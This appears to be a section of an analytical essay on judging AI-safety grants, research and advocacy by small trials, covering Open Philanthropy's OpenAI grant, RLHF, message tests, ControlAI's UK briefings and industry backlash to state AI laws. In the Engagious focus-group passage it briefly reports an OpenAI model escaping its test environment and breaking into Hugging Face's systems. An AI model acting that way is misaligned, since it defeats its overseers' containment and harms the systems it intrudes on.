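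Much larger accelerations are hard to measure even inside a company. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that a survey about the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and earlier research showing that accurate answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR later assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Globaia, which summarised that assessment in a graphic, describes the result as a subjective estimate for one company. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

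Whether the 200 projects do more harm than good depends on how much harm each day of acceleration does. Suppose each project also does 1 unit of good, which its trial measures correctly. If a day of acceleration does 3 units of harm, each project has a net effect of −0.5. The trials would show a total benefit of 200, but the true total would be −100. If a day does only 1 unit of harm, the true total is +100. Unlike in the earlier examples of small harms that add up, the harm here doesn't have to grow faster than the benefit for the total to be negative. Each project's net effect has the same sign from the beginning, but the funder sees only the benefit.

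### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) announced a recommended grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger partnership in response.

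Open Philanthropy expected more of the benefit to come from the partnership than from what OpenAI did with the money. It thought that a few organisations at the frontier of AI would strongly influence safety research and policy, and that OpenAI might well be extraordinarily important if AI transformed the world within 20 years. It also expected that working closely with OpenAI would help it respond to situations nobody could predict. But the two organisations had started with different views. OpenAI had emphasised distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought could either reduce or increase the danger.

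Open Philanthropy had been more cautious with MIRI. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)* describes a first grant of $500,000 in 2016, made despite strong reservations about MIRI's research, followed by $3.75 million over three years. Its first grant to OpenAI was 60 times as large as its first grant to MIRI.

An early critique, Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued that OpenAI was probably not working on the problems most relevant to superintelligence. It also argued that OpenAI, by presenting its work as a route to safety, drew money and attention away from organisations that were working on those problems. Later critics have focused on acceleration. They say that the grant helped a company that sped up AI, and that it encouraged people concerned about safety to work there and made the company's products seem safer than they were.

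Someone on the funder's side of the deal later defended the grant in an online discussion, after rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. They thought there was practically no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. More likely, OpenAI would have raised money again sooner and created its commercial arm before 2019, or other donors would have given more. They therefore hoped the grant had slowed AI development slightly.

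A critic in the same discussion was less sure that the money made no difference, and compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough that attracts large investors. A $30 million grant gives an organisation with no other money a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. For an organisation that can already afford 100 draws, the grant raises the chance from 63% to 73%, and for one that can afford 1,000, it makes almost no difference. OpenAI's original backers had pledged up to $1 billion, so the grant's effect depends on how much of that OpenAI could have used. The defender thought the urn was a bad comparison, because laboratories can raise money on the strength of smaller achievements.

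A smaller first stage might have been a $1 million grant for a year of safety research, closer to what OpenAI had originally asked about. It could have shown whether OpenAI's researchers did useful safety work and whether its leaders listened to advice. But it probably would not have come with a board seat, so it would not have tested the main expected benefit. It also could not have shown what would happen after OpenAI created a commercial arm in 2019 and released ChatGPT in 2022.

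Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a more thorough one after three years, to assess whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force and/or whether the partnership was helping it become one. The first criterion directly addresses whether OpenAI's effect was good or bad, which few renewal criteria do. But the "and/or" meant the grant could be renewed because the partnership was a good influence, even if OpenAI was doing harm overall. The three-year review would also have come at the end of the grant's term, when Open Philanthropy could no longer withhold any of the $30 million.

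Another difficulty was that the funder had personal ties to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A reviewer without such ties would have been better placed to conclude that OpenAI was doing harm, though the ties don't show that the grant was a mistake.

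The public still has little evidence about what the board seat achieved. One participant in the online discussion recalled an Open Philanthropy staff member saying that it had led to good changes she was not free to describe. Karnofsky has since said that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, but that OpenAI has also done good things and set important precedents. Critics point to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. Karnofsky had left the board by then. An early trial could hardly have tested the board's power in such a conflict, because OpenAI did not yet have investors with billions of dollars at stake.

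### The stages of RLHF

RLHF developed in stages, as Christiano recounts in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The first project succeeded in 2017, but an early attempt with language models that year did not look promising enough to expand. His colleagues finished a larger language-model project in 2019. The team then improved the method until it seemed ready for products, and a separate group took it further. Each stage provided evidence about whether the method worked, but not about the investment that followed ChatGPT.

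A review of the likely commercial effects might even have been reassuring. Habryka recalls Christiano arguing, before ChatGPT, that RLHF was unlikely to matter much commercially, because otherwise more researchers interested in capabilities would have been working on it, though Habryka says he may be misremembering the details. If his account is right, the early lack of commercial interest looked like evidence of safety, when companies may only have failed to notice the method's value yet.

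A later comparison came closer to isolating what RLHF added. OpenAI released two similar language models, the first trained on examples that human reviewers had rated highly and the next trained with RLHF. Christiano said that head-to-head comparisons suggested a real but modest improvement, which supports his view that ChatGPT would have succeeded without RLHF. But the two models may have differed in other ways. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that average scores on ordinary tests are a poor guide to how a product will behave when hostile users try to make it misbehave. A large company may care more about avoiding a few scandalous answers than about a small gain in accuracy.

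OpenAI could have tested this more directly with a limited release, giving similar groups of customers two chatbots that were identical except for RLHF and comparing how much customers used each one and how often it embarrassed the company. That would have helped to settle how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's appeal. It would have revealed much less about the race between companies, since Google was unlikely to change its plans because of a small private test. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its public release. Habryka had not expected such rapid growth, and he raised his estimate of the product's impact by 50%.

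Christiano also questions how much harm acceleration does. He argues that if developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated their models for longer. Progress would have been slower for a while, then more abrupt when companies realised their mistake and rushed to catch up, which he thinks would have cancelled most of the benefit of the delay. He also expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so an extra week in 2018 was worth relatively little. On this view, 100 days of acceleration early on may do much less harm than 100 days later.

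His critics disagree. One replied that it would be better for everyone to agree not to rush, and doubted that more advanced AI would make safety research easier. Habryka worried about who had joined the race as well as its speed. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leading AI laboratories and expected their involvement to make regulation harder. Another participant thought it might make regulation easier, since large companies sometimes welcome rules that burden smaller competitors. People could therefore agree on how many days RLHF had saved and still disagree about whether the race it encouraged was harmful.

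Safety researchers could have learned more about the benefits of RLHF from a smaller first stage. Christiano had wanted RLHF partly as a foundation for more ambitious methods, in which AI systems debate each other or break hard questions into easier ones. He expected those methods to start working on models about 100 times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. Small tests could have revealed this early and weakened the case for hurrying. Christiano says the most compelling argument against his work's impact is that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. In 2023, researchers reviewing the method still found relatively little public work that systematically described its flaws, which suggests that the field had not yet learned all that Christiano hoped it would from the early start.

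### Would it have happened anyway?

Defenders of both the OpenAI grant and RLHF reply that the same progress would have happened without them. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one critic argued that his work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did net harm by making AI more capable if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if it was bound to happen, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

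He is right that the dilemma is too simple. Suppose that each year of having a technique earlier produces 3 units of useful safety research and 2 units of harm through acceleration. The net effect is +3 if others would have developed the technique three years later, and +0.25 if they would have done so three months later. The fact that others would have developed it anyway makes the net effect smaller but doesn't change its sign, because the benefit and the harm shrink in the same proportion.

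If the benefit and harm of developing a technique early begin at different times, the net effect can depend on when others would have developed it. Christiano says that his team worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially and that others would have developed it once it did. Suppose a technique appears in 2017 but has no commercial effect until 2022. Each year of early access gives safety research 3 units of benefit, and each year of early commercial use does 10 units of harm. If others would have had the technique ready by 2021, the early start does no harm and has a net effect of +12. If they would not have had it until 2025, the benefit is 24 and the harm is 30, for a net effect of −6.

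Christiano and Habryka disagree about which of these cases is closer to the truth. Christiano thinks that another OpenAI team, led by John Schulman, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka is unconvinced because Schulman was partly motivated by safety. He also says that when ChatGPT appeared, no other organisation focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded. A pilot at OpenAI could not have settled this, because the answer depends on what people elsewhere would have done without the pilot.

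For the OpenAI grant, the reply applies mainly to the money. If other donors would have given the $30 million anyway, Open Philanthropy's money neither sped OpenAI up nor helped it. Most of the grant's effect would then have come from the board seat, and the seat's value would depend on whether Karnofsky used it better than whoever would otherwise have had that influence.

The reply that someone else would have done the work anyway is also weaker for a funder who supports many similar projects. Suppose five safety teams could each develop the same technique this year, and no commercial team would manage it for another three years. Each safety team can truthfully say that another would have developed it anyway, but together they bring it forward by three years. A funder who supports all five therefore has to ask when the technique would have appeared without any of them.

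## Small advocacy campaigns and message tests

A trial grant can take a year to produce results a funder can judge. Campaigners can find out in two days which of several messages people prefer, and in about a year whether politicians will sign a statement. Both results are proxy outcomes. They are indirect evidence that a campaign will lead to a new law, and even less direct evidence that it will lower the risk of catastrophe.

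### Which message moves people?

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, published a trial in March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI. The researchers assigned the texts at random and had registered their plan in advance. They measured how willing people were to act and scored the harms on an index: environmental damage 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

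The index ranks the harms, but it doesn't show how many more supporters a campaign would gain by choosing one over another. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. The petition figure doesn't show how many people the texts persuaded, because some would have signed anyway. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but this doesn't show that anger caused it. The researchers chose which text people read but didn't control how angry they felt, and people already inclined to act may also anger more easily.

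Message tests are cheap. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, Social Change Lab planned eight groups each in Britain and the United States and put the cost of recruiting participants at $13,175. If the British trial split its participants equally, each group had about 430 people. With groups that size, if the true signing rates for a petition were 25% in one group and 30% in another, the estimated difference would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points and would reach statistical significance less than half the time. A ranking of messages from such a trial is more trustworthy at the top and bottom than in the middle.

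*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier American test in which people compared messages directly. The Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, two organisations concerned with the effects of AI, surveyed 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction were in the middle, and those about existential risk (the danger that AI destroys humanity) did worst overall. Existential risk ranked last or second-last for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract puts it last "across all demographics".

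Each message was shown more than 3,500 times, so the ranking is probably quite precise. But a forced choice can't show whether any message helps. Suppose four messages reduce the share of people willing to contact a politician by 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points. Respondents who judge them perfectly will pick the first as the most compelling, and a campaign that adopts it will still lose support. A score of zero only means that people picked a message as best and worst equally often. Detecting a harmful message requires comparing people who saw it with people who saw no message.

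A message test can also only rank the themes it includes. The environment came first in Britain, but the American test had no environmental theme. Jobs, which did best in America, came well behind the environment in Britain. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people worried about their jobs but rarely connected that worry to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. The message people find most compelling may therefore not be the one that gets them to act.

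### From a private answer to a public contest

People can be wrong about what would persuade them, so a campaign that relies on what they say can choose a weaker message. The London School of Economics describes research on climate campaigns in which people said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them. When the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people, urgent messages and direct instructions worked better.

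Stated intentions are a poor guide to how many people will act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. About 43% said they would sign a petition on AI and automation, but only about 3% followed the link and signed.

The researchers randomly showed some participants an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. Participants could then choose among three petitions, one for each outlook.

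| Statement | Share wanting politicians to intervene | Share willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | down 2.6 points | down 3.0 points |
| Pessimistic | up 6.7 points | no significant change |
| Balanced | up 4.0 points | down 3.5 points |

The balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less willing to sign any petition. Nearly all of the fall in signatures came from the optimistic petition, which asked for policies to promote AI. A campaigner for regulation might therefore welcome the result, but one who counted only total signatures might conclude that the statement had backfired.

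These changes are all in what people said they would do. Even a trial of this size was too small to show reliably whether real signatures moved the same way. If the balanced statement reduced real signatures in the same proportion as willingness to sign, the rate would fall from about 3% to 2.8%. That drop is roughly half a standard error, so the trial would show a rise instead about 30% of the time by chance.

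When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in their views on policy. By then the United States had held a presidential election and the German government had fallen. This made the follow-up a hard test of one short text, but a campaign for a new law has to keep its support through such events.

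Showing people a message once, in private, also leaves out opponents' replies. The closest thing to a reply in the survey was the optimistic statement, which opposed restrictions. It reduced willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 2.3 points, while the pessimistic statement, which favoured restrictions, did not significantly increase it.

In a public campaign, people hear a message several times, discuss it with friends, learn which politicians support it and see the other side attack it. Suppose a message raises support for a law by 5 points but provokes opponents to run an advertising campaign that lowers it by 8. A message test would correctly measure the 5-point gain, but support would fall by 3 points in the public campaign. Organised opposition is therefore a scale-only harm, which a message test of any size would miss.

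Focus groups can include an opposing argument, but only as someone else imagines opponents would make it. The research firm Engagious played scripts to conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026 and recorded their reactions moment by moment (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The July script argued for worrying about catastrophe by citing warnings from the heads of AI companies, which persuaded liberals more than conservatives. The August script described a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Participants found the danger much more believable in August.

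The incident may well explain the difference between the two rounds, but Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script, so the comparison doesn't isolate the incident's effect. Participants were unimpressed by a rival script about the benefits of AI. A real opponent would presumably drop the arguments that failed and develop better ones. Some conservative men raised one when they worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated its own companies.

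Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public concern about jobs and children will lead to rules, such as independent audits and safety testing before release, that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They acknowledge that campaigns might produce only superficial measures or provoke opponents into dismissing the danger as a moral panic. Both outcomes depend on what politicians and companies do after the public has reacted, so a survey of the public can't test for either.

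### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a non-profit, tested a different approach by going directly to politicians. It wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff wrote to British lawmakers they did not know, offered to brief them on the risk of human extinction and asked them to support a public statement. ControlAI says it started this work in November 2024, though its annual results begin in December.

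The statement mentions that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. It doesn't specify what that regulation should contain.

Nearly all the figures on the campaign come from ControlAI itself. Its *2025 Impact report* claims that ControlAI briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and gained more than 110 British supporters. The figure of 200 seems to include parliamentarians from other countries, since ControlAI's page on its British work gives a total of just over 150. lgonza, a member of Torchbearer Community, co-wrote the most detailed account, which compares the campaign with others and draws on ControlAI's reports and information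 from its staff. According to this account, 125 lawmakers had signed the statement by 5 May 2026, 93 of them in the UK Parliament and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. It employed between 9 and 15 people over the period, about three of whom worked directly on briefing British politicians.

About 48.5% of politicians who had not already given their support did so after a meeting. If all 160 meetings were with different politicians who had not yet signed, that would account for about 78 supporters. The other 45 or so would have signed without a meeting or before it began, and some of them may have needed little persuasion. The rate also covers only politicians who agreed to meet, who were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the invitation.

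The campaign produced useful evidence about methods. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with winning about five to ten supporters. That is one supporter for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with one for roughly every two meetings.

The audience also matters. Extinction was the weakest theme in both surveys of the public, but ControlAI centred its briefings on it and won over about half of the politicians it met. A politician who has agreed to a meeting can ask questions and hear the whole argument, while a survey respondent sees a sentence or two. Nobody briefed a similar group of politicians about jobs, so it is unknown whether that would have worked better.

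### Comparison with other campaigns

In a co-written post, lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it was among the fastest and most efficient. The comparison is not independent, because some ControlAI staff founded and belong to Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft. The post discloses all this and invites criticism.

Its headline figure is 94 new supporters a year, which combines members of the House of Commons (MPs), members of the House of Lords and members of the devolved legislatures. Some of the other campaigns counted only MPs. ControlAI's 93 supporters in the UK Parliament were almost equally divided between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs. The post's own figures then give a less flattering picture:

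| Campaign | Aim | All supporters per year | MPs per year | Supporters per year for each person working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding AI regulation | 94 | about 35 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and nature law | 45 | about 35 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on EU membership | 87 | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask | Climate law | 118 | 118 | 6–12 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at about the same rate as Zero Hour, and much more slowly than the People's Pledge. It may not have been more efficient than Zero Hour, depending on whether Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament. ControlAI still did well for a small organisation with no political contacts and an unfamiliar cause. All the other campaigns started with at least one advantage that it lacked, such as founders who knew Parliament or strong existing public concern.

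Other differences make the ranking uncertain. The Big Ask counted signatures on a parliamentary motion, which commits an MP to very little. Zero Hour's average covers five and a half years, while ControlAI's covers only 16 months. Campaigns often win their easiest supporters first, so ControlAI's rate may fall.

The post acknowledges that signatures are not policy, that some politicians might have reached similar views without a briefing, and that ControlAI's results may reflect the skill of its staff more than the method. The comparison also judges campaigns by how many politicians they recruited, which doesn't show whether they did good. One of the eight comparators is the Net Zero Scrutiny Group, a group of Conservative MPs who opposed policies for cutting carbon emissions to net zero, while Zero Hour wanted stronger climate laws. It is hard to see how both could have been doing good.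 The People's Pledge got the referendum it wanted, and people still disagree about whether that was good for Britain.

### From signatures to policy

Two debates in the House of Lords followed in January 2026. In March, Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with the group's help. The amendment would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it, but the House of Commons had not yet considered it as of May.

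These results are stronger than signatures, because politicians had to spend time on the subject and commit to a specific proposal, though they do not show that the proposal would make anyone safer. A shutdown power could stop a dangerous system running in a British data centre. It could also encourage companies to move their most advanced systems to countries with weaker oversight. The first effect might easily be larger, but counting the amendment's sponsors would not show this.

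ControlAI's own request has also changed. By August 2026, its *Superintelligent AI* called for a ban on developing superintelligent systems, well beyond the regulation mentioned in the original statement. In September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in the United States and Britain sought a ban. A week later, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's version. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

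The 125 signatures are therefore weak evidence of support for a ban. Some politicians who want binding regulation may think a ban is unnecessary or impossible to enforce. If regulation would do good but a ban would do harm, early success in asking for regulation could have encouraged people to expand the campaign after its effect had become harmful.

In late November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was in danger of advancing faster than people's ability to control it. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he plans to make control of AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies, and wants its members to sign an agreement in November 2027. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by May, and its work with Parliament may have made such a speech easier to give. But Burnham might have said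 the same without ControlAI, since he cited the government's own AI Security Institute and said that the prospect of AI building better AI without human involvement had come much closer in recent months.

### ControlAI's case for expanding

Andrea Miotti (2026), the founder of ControlAI, calls its British campaign "our proof of concept" and says the organisation can repeat it elsewhere. He argues that most politicians have never heard of the danger from superintelligence, and that countries will accept the burdens of preventing it only if their leaders understand the danger. ControlAI wants to build a coalition of countries that would ban superintelligence at home and negotiate international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. Miotti says that a team of fewer than 15 people produced the results so far, and that more money would let the organisation reach every G7 country.

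ControlAI began the expansion in small steps, with one person each in Canada and Germany and slightly more than one in the United States. The comparison with other campaigns gives these figures for the period up to about May 2026:

| Country | Staff briefing politicians | Reported contacts | Contacts per staff member per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | about 3 | 160 meetings in 16 months | 3 |
| Canada | 1 | 100 lawmakers in 9 months | 11 |
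| United States | about 1.2 | 18 members of Congress in 9 months | 2 |

The American staff also briefed aides in more than 90 congressional offices, so the last figure understates their work. In Canada, the briefings contributed to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. These results support Miotti's claim that politicians in other countries will agree to meet, although members of Congress seem harder to meet.

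The work in Canada and the United States started around August 2025, several months before the debates in the House of Lords. The first decision to expand could therefore be based on British meetings and signatures, but not on any later effect on policy. When Miotti argued for further expansion in March 2026, he could also cite the debates and the amendment, but he did not name any result that would have been a reason to stop.

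The British campaign also provides little evidence about how opponents would respond elsewhere. AI companies and their allies held at least 530 recorded meetings with British ministers between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. lgonza cites this as evidence that ControlAI succeeded in a hostile environment, but the companies mostly talked to ministers while ControlAI mostly talked to politicians outside the government, and nothing suggests that the companies' meetings were a response to its campaign. The companies may have seen no need to oppose a statement that had little chance of becoming law. They would have more reason to fight a bill in the United States, where several leading AI companies are based.

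How much this matters depends on what a donor already believes. A donor who is confident that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and that informed politicians would respond sensibly, mainly needed to know whether politicians would listen. The British campaign gave that donor a good reason to fund more campaigning. Another donor might fear that the campaign will lead to badly designed laws or make AI safety a partisan cause. ControlAI's speed in winning political support would not reassure that donor.

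## Political backlash and lasting damage to reputation

ControlAI's British statement had no legal force, so AI companies had little reason to fight it. In the United States, safety advocates have helped pass state laws that bind companies, and AI investors and executives have funded a large campaign against such laws.

### When opposition becomes worth its cost

Companies that oppose a campaign have to pay lobbyists and advertisers, and they use up political favours they may need later. Let p be the chance that campaigners win a law if nobody opposes them, L the loss that the law would cause its opponents, and K the cost of organising. Opposition rarely stops a law for certain, so let r be the fraction by which it would cut the law's chances. Opponents who care only about money will organise if

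r · p · L > K

The expected loss is p · L, and r · p · L is the part of it that they can prevent.

Suppose a law would cost an industry $2 billion, and the industry could halve the law's chance of passing by spending $50 million on opposition. Opposition is then worth the money only if the law would otherwise have more than a 5% chance of passing. A pilot campaign with a 1% chance of success creates an expected loss of $20 million. Opposing it would save only $10 million, so the industry leaves it alone. A large campaign with a 20% chance of success creates an expected loss of $400 million, so the industry spends $50 million to save $200 million.

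Suppose also that the law would do 100 units of good, but that organised opponents have a 30% chance of passing their own law that does 50 units of harm, for example by abolishing existing safety rules. The large campaign's expected effect is then 10 − 15 = −5, whereas multiplying the pilot's value of +1 by 20 would give +20.

Opponents respond to the total threat. A 1% chance of such a law in one state would not justify spending the $50 million, but the same chance in each of ten states would if one organisation could fight in all ten. The threshold also depends on who pays. If five companies share the loss equally and each waits for the others to act, a company acting alone saves only a fifth as much, so p has to exceed 25% before it spends the money. A trade group, or an investor with stakes in many companies, will act at a lower p.

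Once opponents have organised, their staff and donors are already in place, so the next fight costs them less. If it costs only $5 million, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and they would oppose even a campaign the size of the original pilot. Campaigners therefore can't undo the backlash by returning to a smaller scale.

Political spending can start suddenly, as it did when Google responded to two California bills on paying for journalism, a dispute unrelated to AI safety. LAist reports that Google's payments to two advocacy groups one summer gave them budgets hundreds of times larger than in the spring. Almost all of their spending that quarter went to advertising firms. Campaigners who had measured the opposition in spring would have found very little of it.

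### SB 1047 and SB 53

In February 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. According to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, he had put forward an "intent bill" in September 2023. An intent bill announces a plan without binding anyone, so companies had little to gain by fighting it.

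California's SB 1047 would have required AI developers to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could hold them liable if models they controlled caused harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would also have had to be able to turn those models off. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters about the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to state senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that it would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in technology.

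The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, citing safety as one of his reasons. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove equally dangerous. He was therefore claiming that the bill itself might do harm, but he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The message is poor evidence of how much the lobbying mattered, because a governor who had given in to pressure would be unlikely to say so.

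Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations. Wiener changed a new bill, SB 53, to follow their report more closely (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their approach to catastrophic risks. It also protects whistleblowers, creates a way to report serious safety incidents and lets the attorney general seek penalties from companies that don't comply (California Governor's Office, 2025, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*).

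Companies had less to lose from these rules, and several objected less, as the inequality predicts. Anthropic supported SB 53, Meta called it "a positive step", and OpenAI said it was pleased with the path California had created. Two trade groups still asked Newsom to veto the bill.

SB 1047 may have delayed regulation in California by a year and left the state with a weaker law. It may also have made SB 53 possible by prompting Newsom to consult experts and by making disclosure look modest in comparison. Lima-Strong traces SB 53 back to SB 1047, which supports the second view, but nobody can observe what would have happened if Wiener had started with the narrower bill.

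### Leading the Future and the attempt to override the states

Before Newsom signed SB 53, opponents of state AI laws had started a larger operation, a super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its official filing for August to December 2025, lists $50.3 million in receipts. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million on 22 August, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million on 12 September. Because these few donors supplied nearly all the money, the network did not need to persuade a whole industry to share the cost.

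The filing covers only the main committee. NOTUS (2026) reports that the wider network, including its nonprofits, said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. By April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written the RAISE Act, his state's AI safety law, and was running for Congress. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that the group's two strategists said his legislation would "handcuff" the country's ability to lead on AI. Shortly after the first advertisements began, New York's governor was reportedly considering a weaker version of the act. The timing suggests that the campaign may have influenced her, but she could have had other reasons.

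The Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. Only Congress can override state laws (Roll Call, *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard*, 2026), and it had not done so by late November 2026.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Budget bill would have denied some federal money to states that regulated AI heavily | Senate removed the provision, 99–1 |
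| December 2025 | Republicans tried to add a ban on state AI laws to a defence bill | They dropped the plan |
| December 2025 | Executive order created a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold broadband funds | No court ruling yet |
| March 2026 | White House proposed a single national standard | No law |
| June 2026 | Two members of the House drafted a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Democrats want to spare stronger state laws |
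| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules displace some state laws | Still a proposal |

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a more definite loss in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court ruled and without Congress forcing a change, Colorado replaced the act with one that removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group.

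But the pressure for a national standard also produced proposals that could improve safety. The House draft in June paired its freeze with independent audits of large AI developers every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Advocates could regard the fight over state laws as useful or disastrous, depending on whether they expect these duties to survive along with the freeze.

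### How much of the opposition did advocates cause?

Leading the Future's choice of Bores is good evidence that safety legislation influenced where the money went, but weaker evidence that the money would not have been spent without such legislation.

Citation Needed, which tracks political spending, describes the network as explicitly modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and says that the two share a strategist. Meta also set up a super PAC to oppose state AI rules, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). Lobbying firms also earned a record $37.2 million from federal work on AI in the last quarter of 2025, 38% more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

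Cryptocurrency companies faced regulation too, so Fairshake's history doesn't show that industries spend such sums when nobody threatens them. But AI companies would have had state laws to oppose even if nobody had campaigned about extinction. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI.

The spending fits this explanation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's total at $54 million or more, of which $8 million, about 15%, went towards defeating Bores. Much of the rest supported candidates in safe seats, many with little record on AI. That looks more like an effort to win general goodwill in Congress than a reprisal against safety advocates. But one well-publicised defeat can frighten many legislators. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The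 Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth, who runs a group critical of the technology industry, as saying that the network wanted to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety".

Advocates probably provoked the attack on Bores, but the industry would probably have spent heavily on politics without them. If four-fifths of the $54 million would have been spent anyway, advocates are responsible for about $11 million of opposing money, and for any added hostility in how the rest was spent.

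### The 2026 elections

The opposition provoked its own backlash. Citation Needed describes Public First, a network that supports candidates who favour regulation, as a response to Leading the Future. Public First spent more than $63 million in all, including $15 million supporting Bores, who lost his Democratic primary in June. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million raised by the affiliated Public First Action.

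Attacking Bores also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million after strong objections from OpenAI's employees, and another major donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

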